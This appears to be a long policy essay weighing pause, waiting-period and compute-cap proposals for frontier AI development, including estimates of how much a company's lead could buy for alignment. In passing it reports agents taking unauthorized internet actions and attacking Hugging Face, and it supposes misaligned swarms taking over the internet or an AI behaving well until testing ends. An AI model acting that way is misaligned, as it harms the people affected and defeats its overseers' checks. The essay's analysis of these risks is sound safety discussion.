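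Events in September 2026 show how disputed such a reading could be. Early that month, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies had temporarily halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. Suppose Anthropic had promised in the spring to pause if OpenAI did. Anthropic's staff would have disagreed about whether this triggered the promise, since OpenAI had stopped only one kind of training, for a limited time, because something had gone wrong. It would be just as hard to say whether Anthropic was following OpenAI's example or responding to the same kind of trouble.

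*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Any company waiting for a sign that its rivals were willing to slow down now had a public statement from each of them, which was about as clear a sign as it could hope for, but the AI Futures Project was still asking for a pause eleven weeks later.

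A pact between competitors might also violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs had based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but the risk of one is a reason for a cautious legal department to prefer a pause that involves no agreement. Even then, lawyers might worry about a public offer to stay paused for as long as named rivals did the same.

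So Irving has good reason to deny that the conditional promise is always easier to get. But his plan doesn't remove the ambiguity, because before resuming, the company has to judge whether its rivals have paused, and the evidence may be just as unclear. The advantage of his plan is that the company has already stopped. If its executives can't agree on what a rival is doing, it stays paused until somebody makes the case for restarting or the announced date arrives, whereas a company that had only made a conditional promise would keep training.

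Who moves first also matters. Five companies could all sincerely say they would pause if the others did, and all keep training while they waited. Irving's plan gives them a way out of that deadlock if one company is willing to accept the disadvantages of going first.

Irving's criticism also applies to Alexander's fallback, in which several careful companies pause together just before superintelligence. Each company would have to be satisfied that the others had stopped. They would be doing this for the first time, in a hurry, when a few weeks of secret training might decide the race. They could learn from a trial now which promises they can check and which definitions have loopholes, while a mistake would do less harm.

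### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B both fear misaligned AI, and each must decide whether to pause. Each cell of this table lists A's result first. The numbers are invented for illustration and measure how much better or worse a company considers the outcome than an ordinary race, which counts as zero.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 20, 20 | −3, 5 |
| A continues | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

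If A expects B to continue, A does better by continuing, which gets it 0 instead of −3. If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing, which gets it 20 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Both companies want both to pause, and they fail to do so only if they don't trust each other. It helps if A pauses first and lets B see, because B will then pause to get 20 instead of 5.

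Now suppose each company would value having the field to itself at 30 instead of 5. B will continue even if A has paused, because 30 is more than the 20 it would get from a joint pause, and A would do the same in B's place. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies race even though both would be better off with a joint pause, and A only hurts itself by pausing first.

*Pacing the Frontier* describes the pressure companies feel not to slow down alone. They would feel it in either game, because a company that pauses alone loses 3 points in both. The pressure therefore doesn't show whether a company would refuse to follow a pause or is only afraid to lead one. A doesn't know how badly B wants to win, and B may not admit it if asked, but a trial pause is one way for A to find out.

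B might join a pause that A plans to end, even if it would refuse to join a permanent one. If A stopped for good, B could refuse and keep whatever it gained, whereas if A will be back in two months, B gains two months by refusing and then has to race again. Supporters of SURA could reply that a company willing to lose everything is more convincing about the danger than one that has said it will return. The public may find it more convincing, but a rival deciding whether to pause also has to consider what it can win by refusing.

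Irving's pause resembles "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But Axelrod's programs played each other many times, so a player who lost a few points early could recover them. Companies racing to superintelligence may get only a few rounds, and the first to get there might end the game. This is a reason to try a short pause while the company that pauses could still recover if the others ignored it.

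### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose A is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two months. If nobody follows, it resumes with a two-month lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that standard, four months would be a comfortable lead.

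For the sake of illustration, say that a joint pause would raise humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and that losing two months of lead would lower it by 3. If *p* is the chance that A's rivals follow, the trial improves the odds when

20*p* > 3(1 − *p*).

So *p* has to be greater than 3/23, or about 13 percent. If A has a 30 percent chance of being followed, the trial is worth 3.9 points on average.

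The length of the pause is the only number A can choose. Nobody knows the 20, the 3 or the chance that others would follow, and even the four months would be an estimate, because companies don't publish everything their unreleased models can do.

The threshold is low because the gain in the example is much bigger than the loss. If *G* is the gain from a joint pause and *L* is the loss from a failed trial, *p* has to be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose only one rival joins and a careless company is close behind them both. The joint pause can't last long, so it might add only 5 points, and A then needs a 37.5 percent chance of being followed. If the full 20 points depend on three rivals all joining, and each independently has an even chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 12.5 percent, just short of the threshold. In reality their decisions wouldn't be independent, since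 a second company's pause would put more pressure on the others.

The 3-point loss is hard to estimate. A failed trial replaces two months of alignment research at the brink with two months of research on today's models, and the loss is the difference in value between them. Alexander thinks the months at the brink are especially valuable, so he would presumably use a larger number. The loss is smaller if B relies on A's ideas and slows down while A is paused, because A then loses less than two months of lead. If a trial helped the fallback, as Mowshowitz expects of reasonable forms of SURA, it would be worth trying even if nobody followed.

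The calculation also assumes that without a trial, the companies would race as usual, but Alexander thinks A should first try to negotiate a joint pause. If negotiation alone had a 10 percent chance of producing the same pause, a trial would be worthwhile only if it raised the overall chance to about 22 percent. If Irving is right that companies rarely act on promises of this kind, the chance from negotiation is below 10 percent, and the threshold falls back toward 13 percent. A could also pause while it negotiated.

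A failed trial might make later pauses harder. Staff who had spent two months watching a rival catch up might not want to try again, and investors could cite the failure when the company proposed to stop at the brink. But the company would also know how to carry out a pause, and its rivals would have less reason to call its next offer a bluff. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

With similarly invented numbers, an unconditional stop needs much better odds. If losing the entire four-month lead means a loss of 10 points, the company needs a one-in-three chance of being followed. It is reasonable to value the last two months of the lead more than the first two, because a company with a very short lead may need most of it as a margin for error.

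### Pausing before China agrees

The AI Futures Project now proposes a similar sequence for American AI development as a whole. In his response to Amodei on 1 December 2026, Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He wrote that the United States should then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as AI 2040's Plan A or Plan S. It should resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race "come what may". Even then, it should go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down, as in AI 2040's Plan B.

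In *AI 2040*, the two governments make a deal before either seriously regulates its own companies. The project had already begun to reconsider that order in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said it might be good to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement. They argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

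How far this helps depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a full American pause would use it up in that time if Chinese developers kept their normal speed, or in one to two years if they fell to half speed. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, took about a year to negotiate, even though the two countries had decades of practice. A treaty on AI could easily take longer, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have a reason to prolong the talks. The American government would have to judge whether China was bargaining hard or stalling, using the kind of ambiguous evidence that Irving says companies handle badly. Governments have intelligence agencies to help them, but they also misjudge one another.

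Lifland accepts the risk because he doesn't think using the lead to slow down would make AI safe enough anyway. He thinks making the danger very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. If he is right, a pause that fails to bring China into negotiations wastes months that probably wouldn't have been enough. Alexander hopes a few months just before superintelligence might be enough, so he has more to lose from the same pause.

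| Position | Who stops | When | What happens if rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURA | Each worried company or country, alone | At once | It stays stopped |
| Irving's pause | One company | Before others agree | It resumes training |
| AI Futures Project | American developers | As soon as possible | They resume slowly if talks with China fail |
| Alexander's Plan C | Careful companies, together | At the brink of superintelligence | They release their system just before a careless rival can |

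A supporter of SURA could welcome the first step of the AI Futures Project's plan but not the last, which allows the United States to start racing again. Alexander would object that if talks collapsed after nine months, American companies might resume with little or no lead over China, and his fallback would then give them almost no time at the brink. The project's order of steps therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks a deal is fairly likely or the fallback is weak. The plan to slow China down is meant to recover some of the lost time, but it carries the same risk of conflict as AI 2040's Plan B.

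Anthropic is one of the two companies Irving suggests for his trial, and its leaders have so far argued against going first. In June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company wanted developers to be able to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. But it warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. In the November essay that Lifland was answering, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believed it was possible to build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he said, it would stop. This promise did not depend on what rivals did, so in that respect it is roughly what SURA demands,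 though it applies only if Anthropic loses confidence that anyone can build AI safely.

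## The case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei has promised to stop if he loses confidence that anyone can build AI safely. He still has that confidence, and for now he wants the industry to move more slowly. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate, which he said doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which gives principles for a law and lists steps Anthropic had already taken.

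### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or seriously deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

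Amodei changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Those agents did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

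A person with these fears could easily conclude that the companies should stop. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting that conclusion. One of them, the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, counts against an American halt only if China doesn't join it. He seems to doubt that he could get China to join, since the last step of his September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

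Amodei's second reason is the benefits of AI, and it is partly personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year pause would mean 20 million more deaths, or about a quarter of one percent of everyone alive. The pause would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A thirty-year pause would have to lower the risk by more than seven points. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25 percent. If the risk is that high, the benefits are a serious argument against stopping for decades but a weak one against stopping for a year.

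The third reason is that people can build AI safely. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices, so it's a mistake to picture AI as a roll of the dice. He believes careful training, tools for looking inside a model and a willingness to hold it back could make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the larger claim more than he argues for it.

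Amodei also thinks a careful company improves its competitors, through what he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, which would be close to Alexander's fallback. But he admits the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

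Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races and that its rivals follow it in both. He doesn't think this is worthwhile if the "top" is still far from safe. Amodei concedes that the method also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This supports Mowshowitz's argument, because a company that can spread good habits from second place has less reason to be in first.

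### What he would have the law require

Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine the models. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could check whether its safety practices work as described. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Lastly, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

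The rules for internal use matter because a company can use a new model for AI research months before releasing it. A law that covered only public releases would miss the stage that worries Amodei most. He also wants states to be allowed to go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

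Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but he expects bitter arguments over which models are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment isn't yet good enough to settle them. He would rather limit the amount of computing power companies use to make AI more capable, which an auditor can measure.

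The word "pacing" is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how to implement it, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that won't arrive. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. That would cover both a two-week wait and the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, so two people who support pacing may disagree about nearly everything else.

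### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has separately postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

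Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice the six-week delay is. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake delay. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be better evidence than the original six weeks, because it would show that Anthropic was willing to change its schedule to meet its safety standard.

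The stated purposes of the delay were to make the weights harder to steal and the model better aligned. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but this estimate doesn't measure whether the delay achieves either purpose.

### How a waiting period works

Anthropic has also begun testing the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

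Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Until 30 April, its researchers can't use the new model to design experiments or write training code for the next one, so they keep using the previous model for that work. They can still use the new model for alignment research, because the rule covers only work that increases capabilities. Evaluators get two months to look for signs of misalignment before the model helps build its successor. After 30 April, researchers can use the new model to develop the next one, which will have its own 60-day wait once it is finished.

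Without the waiting period, every improvement would start speeding up research the day it was ready. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) quote the comparison in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and explain that the wait slows research less than it seems to, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

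If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, the company could have done in 50 days what the old model helps it do in 60, so the 60-day wait sets its research back by only 10 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set it back by 30 days. The wait also slows research more when new models arrive more often. A company that trained a better model every 20 days would always be doing its research with one about three versions old.

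Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the total effect of such waits. Gould and Bostock used the latest version of the model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
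|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many modest upgrades. The figures for the 14-day wait depend on a company keeping it up throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has called it an experiment.

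These delays are too short by Amodei's own standard. He hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide it. His agency could lengthen the delay, but it would have to act early, before most of the acceleration had happened.

The AI Futures Project has a different proposal for gaining a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have companies disclose how they use their chips, let independent auditors check the figures, and then shift computing power away from capability research. In their example, capability research's share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers, which investors might not mind. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year to be too little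 to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable, such as AI 2040's Plan A or Plan S.

A waiting period and a cap would also work together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would prefer to have both if politics allowed. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more of its effect later.

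Supporters of SURA find this absurdly timid. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations from losing control of its AI, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He knows this is generous, because it assumes that nothing advances during the waits. The 37 days in the table are less than half that.

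Häggström complains more sharply that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it until competitors do. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei would deny that he is on that track, but he does think the longer wait makes AI safer. A waiting period is also easy to reverse. If Anthropic tried 60 days on one model and nobody followed, it could go back to 14 for the next, and on Lifland's figures it would have lost at most a few weeks. Anthropic would therefore lose unusually little by using the longer wait for the kind of trial Irving proposes.

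### Building the brakes

Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, made a more general argument for restraint in March, before the summer's acceleration. He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if AIs do most of the alignment work. If developers can't take that time before they build something able to destroy humanity, he reasons, humanity will be destroyed. Opponents of restraint can deny that this could realistically happen, but if they admit that it could, he writes, their proposal for those cases amounts to "our plan is to die".

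He therefore thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down or stop if better evidence shows that safety requires it. A person can want that ability without wanting to use it today. Amodei's promise to stop depends on this ability. To keep the promise, Anthropic would need a way to discover that its confidence was mistaken and, if it didn't want to stop alone, a way to get others to stop with it.

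Carlsmith is less sure that restraint would work in practice. One obstacle he names, which would also threaten the deal in *AI 2040*, is that inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor ideas. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a hidden 1.5 percent of the world's chips could do as much after five years as nearly half of them could at the start.

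A simple halt, which he calls "red-lighting", is also easier to design internationally than a system that allows alignment research and approves further progress when it is safe enough. Inspectors from several countries could hardly judge a frontier model without seeing how it works, and they would then learn one another's secrets. Amodei's pacing needs such approvals from the beginning, because companies never stop building. An American regulator could manage the approvals more easily than an international one. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules, though still fairly pessimistic.

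Restraint can also do more harm than good. Carlsmith worries most that international control would concentrate power, and that countries would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. Clumsy rules could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might also build up during the restrictions and arrive all at once when they end, before society has adapted. Most of these dangers are larger for a long international halt than for a two-month wait on each model, but so are the possible gains, since waits that short can't help much if alignment needs ten years. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would use a good deal of restraint as AI became very powerful, even though this would delay its benefits.

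### Who can afford to be careful

In the post that Mechanize sponsored, Decker argues that AI companies need market power to pay for safety. The argument follows from ordinary price competition. When several companies sell nearly the same thing, prices fall toward costs, and each company has little money left for precautions.

Anthropic's actions in the autumn fit this theory only partly. Its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, so it could afford to postpone a training run and move a hundred people. Yet the wait it adopted was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends. The Straits Times took this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. A company with market power has the means to be careful, but its shareholders may want the money spent on something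 else.

Decker's argument also supports a rule that applies to every company. If all American companies have to wait 60 days, none loses customers to another by waiting, and none needs a lead before it can wait. The same goes for a joint pause, so his argument is much stronger against one company stopping alone than against all of them stopping together.

Decker and Amodei also expect competition to have different effects. Decker thinks it makes it harder for companies to put resources into safety, while Amodei thinks it spreads good practices because companies compete for recruits who care about those practices. Both can be right about different practices. A company can easily copy a rival's published risk report and impress the people it wants to hire. It is much less likely to copy a practice that slows its research every time it trains a new model.

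American law can't make Chinese developers wait, but in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), writing for the research organization Forethought, argues that the United States can slow down anyway. He argues that its advantage lies more in having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China than in its research lead of a few months. As AIs do more of the research, extra chips let a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The argument weakens if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American chips stay divided among companies. If the argument holds, it also suggests that the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead, which undercuts Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause.

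### Would a stop ever end?

Pacing has one clear advantage over a pause, since development never has to restart. The blogger wolajacy feared that frightened investors would turn a pause into an AI winter. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is about governments and public opinion instead. Its author is uncertain whether a brief pause would be good, but sees a considerable chance that society would end up with what is effectively an indefinite ban. The precedents include bans concerning human genomes, which may never end unless they become impossible to enforce.

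Leicht has almost the opposite worry. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Both fears count against a pause, but they call for different precautions. A government worried about a permanent ban would write an end date into the law, while one worried about a bad restart would keep the ban until the country had met certain conditions, even if that took years.

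KatjaGrace considers a very long halt unlikely, and finds the fear of one so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She thinks people probably won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to people who trust their present selves far more than their future ones, and would give up a great deal to avoid leaving the decision to them. She also expects that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which doesn't worry her much.

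Some past restrictions on research were soon lifted, and others have lasted. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, the work resumed under safety rules and soon led to an industry. Bans on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos have lasted much longer. AI is closer to the first case in that many companies would want to resume and could profit from it. But the biologists needed to agree only on how to contain their experiments, whereas nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe to build.

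A pause can be worth accepting even with a real chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose it would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Someone who thought a permanent halt was exactly as bad as extinction should accept the pause unless they put the chance of permanence above 10 percent. Grace would accept it for a much smaller reduction in risk. The "considerable chance" of an indefinite ban in the forum post could well be above 10 percent. A reader who put the chance that high, and thought a future without superintelligence was as bad as extinction, would reject the pause.

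## How much safety a lead over rivals could buy

Anyone who rejects a pause, or doesn't expect one, has to hope that the leading companies can make superintelligence safe in the time their lead gives them. Alexander's fallback depends on the same hope. If the lead is only a few weeks, or no company would give it up, or a few months of research wouldn't change much, then a company that stops today doesn't lose much.

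### How long is the lead?

Alexander gives the examples of one careful company with a six-month lead and two careful companies with a joint lead of two months. Greenblatt (2025) had allowed for two to nine months in his Plan C, and "AI 2027" forecast that the leading companies would be three to nine months apart. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked that forecast against actual events, and Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the real gap was closer to zero to two months.

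In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) is even more pessimistic about Anthropic, judging from the current situation that the company will probably have less than a month of lead over its rivals to give up.

| Gap | Estimate | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading companies in 2025 | 0–2 months | AI Futures Project, as Hamamoto reports |
| Between American frontier companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
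| Anthropic's lead when the time comes to burn it | Under 1 month | CA23 |
| Leading company's lead in Greenblatt's Plan C | 2–9 months | Greenblatt |
| American companies over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei |

The estimate of zero to two months describes 2025, before Anthropic's progress sped up, and the gap may have grown since. Axios wrote in late November that Anthropic had a lead at the frontier (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). Outsiders also judge the gap mostly by released models, and the companies have stronger ones they haven't released. So a lead of three or four months is possible, but the published estimates give little reason to plan on six.

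Who joins a pause matters more than any of this. If every American frontier company paused together, the nearest rival would be Chinese, and on Amodei's figures the American companies might have a lead of six months or even a year. Anthropic could therefore gain much more time by winning OpenAI's trust than by getting another two weeks ahead of it. But racing encourages Anthropic to extend its lead, which probably doesn't help it win that trust.

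Developers who publish their models' weights make the joint lead harder to measure. Anyone with enough chips can download the weights and train the model further, and the developer cannot recall them. Suppose the best public model is as good as the careful companies' models were eight months ago, but a well-funded newcomer could bring it up to those companies' current level in five months. Their lead is then five months, although comparing release dates would suggest eight.

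A lead can also look longer than it is once AI speeds up research. In AI 2040's story of an unrestrained race, as Hamamoto summarizes it, AI software research runs at five times today's speed in early 2030 and 25 times by the middle of that year. A company three months ahead at that point would have far better AIs than its pursuer, perhaps by a whole generation. But it would still be only three months ahead, because the pursuer would soon speed up in the same way. Executives who judged their lead by the gap in ability would pause for too long.

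If CA23 is right, there is little room for such mistakes. If a company has four weeks, spends one deciding what to do, and keeps one in reserve, it has two weeks left for alignment research.

### Would a company spend it?

The companies' public promises don't quite cover the pause that the fallback needs. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. When a pause was needed, though, a company would more likely be unsure whether AI could be built safely than convinced that it couldn't, and the promise doesn't cover that case. Anthropic has also proposed a pause in which, according to analysts at Fudan University, frontier laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, provided the suspension could be effectively verified. China and the United States would both have to take part. Alexander's fallback is for a world where they haven't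 agreed to pause, so a company could honor Anthropic's proposal in full without ever using its lead to pause alone.

CA23 thinks Anthropic's conduct reveals a plan much closer to Alexander's. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the intelligence explosion. That would be encouraging for Alexander if true, but it is an inference, and nobody can hold Anthropic to the plan because the company hasn't announced it.

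The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to slow down on its own. According to Hamamoto, five of its members estimate a 10 to 20 percent chance that the leading company slows down for at least a month without domestic regulation. They estimate a 25 to 50 percent chance of a race at nearly full speed.

The short story about AI 2040's Plan C shows how a pause might fail. The leading American company reluctantly stops when it is about to fully automate research. Competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can devote a fifth of their computing power to safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and the race resumes. The offer is believable because it would sound responsible to everyone involved and nobody would have to give up first place.

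Even a company that intended to stop might not know when. In CA23's description, the company stops at the most capable AI "it thinks it can control", and it can be wrong about that. Stopping too early wastes part of the lead on weaker research assistants. If the company stops too late, it may already have an AI that it can't control, and such an AI could have good reason to behave well until the tests are over. Each improvement could also make the AI better able to help with alignment, so the company will nearly always have an argument for going one step further.

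Speed makes this worse, because if research runs 25 times faster than today, two weeks of hesitation allow almost a year of progress at today's pace. In those two weeks, the executives would probably see some worrying test results and some plausible explanations for them. Irving doubts that companies act on promises that depend on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Ambiguous evidence about their own models may be no easier to act on, especially for people who have spent years trying to reach this point.

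Embedded evaluators could help, since they would have less at stake. But outside checks depend on sound methods for judging risk, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR was questioning the methodology of risk reports in October. Anthropic's delays this autumn show that a leading company can hold back a model for some weeks when it wants to, but no competitor was about to build superintelligence first at the time.

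### Could a few months be enough?

Alexander's hope is more reasonable than it sounds if AIs at the brink can do alignment research very quickly. AI 2040's race story gives a 25-fold speed-up for AI software research in mid-2030. If AIs sped up alignment research as much, two months would produce about four years of work at today's pace.

The catch is that some of the work may not speed up. Let *s* be the share of today's research time that goes to such work. If the rest becomes 25 times faster, the overall speed-up is

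1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/25).

| Share that can't be sped up | Overall speed-up | What two months are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 times | About 4 years |
| 10 percent | 7.4 times | About 15 months |
| 50 percent | 1.9 times | Just under 4 months |

These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real one. Thousands of AIs could run small experiments side by side, but they would have more trouble shortening a long training run or a trial that tests how a system behaves after several weeks. The slowest step might be human review, because people have to understand the results well enough to decide whether to believe them.

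An essay about Anthropic's culture, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, meaning steps that must be done one after another, however many researchers there are. Fitting ten years of work into two months takes a 60-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast AIs couldn't achieve this if more than a sixtieth of the work had to be done at human speed. The essay also asks whether Anthropic is prepared for the possibility that a pause must last ten years or more. All the leads in the table above are far shorter than that.

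Lifland thinks researchers need many years of slower development to make the risk very small. In the comparison of plans he wrote for *AI 2040*, he is less critical of the fallback than this might suggest. He splits AI 2040's Plan C into "C", a slowdown that the leading company chooses by itself, much like Alexander's fallback, and "C+", which adds domestic regulation. Hamamoto gives Lifland's median estimates, which assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029.

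| AI 2040's plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| C, leader burns some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| B, sabotage of China | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |

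Going from D to C adds about five weeks and raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 points, while going from C to C+ adds nearly five months and only five more points. Extra time is therefore probably not the main benefit of burning the lead. A company willing to stop at all is probably also more careful in other ways, such as giving its safety team more chips or throwing out a model that fails its tests. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, so any one of them is weak evidence. Still, they support Alexander, because they imply that the fallback is worth a good deal even with a short lead. Much of that value seems to come from who is in charge of the leading company.

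This also matters for the demand that worried employees resign. If carefulness accounts for more of the 15 points than the five weeks do, losing careful employees could hurt the fallback more than losing a few weeks of lead would.

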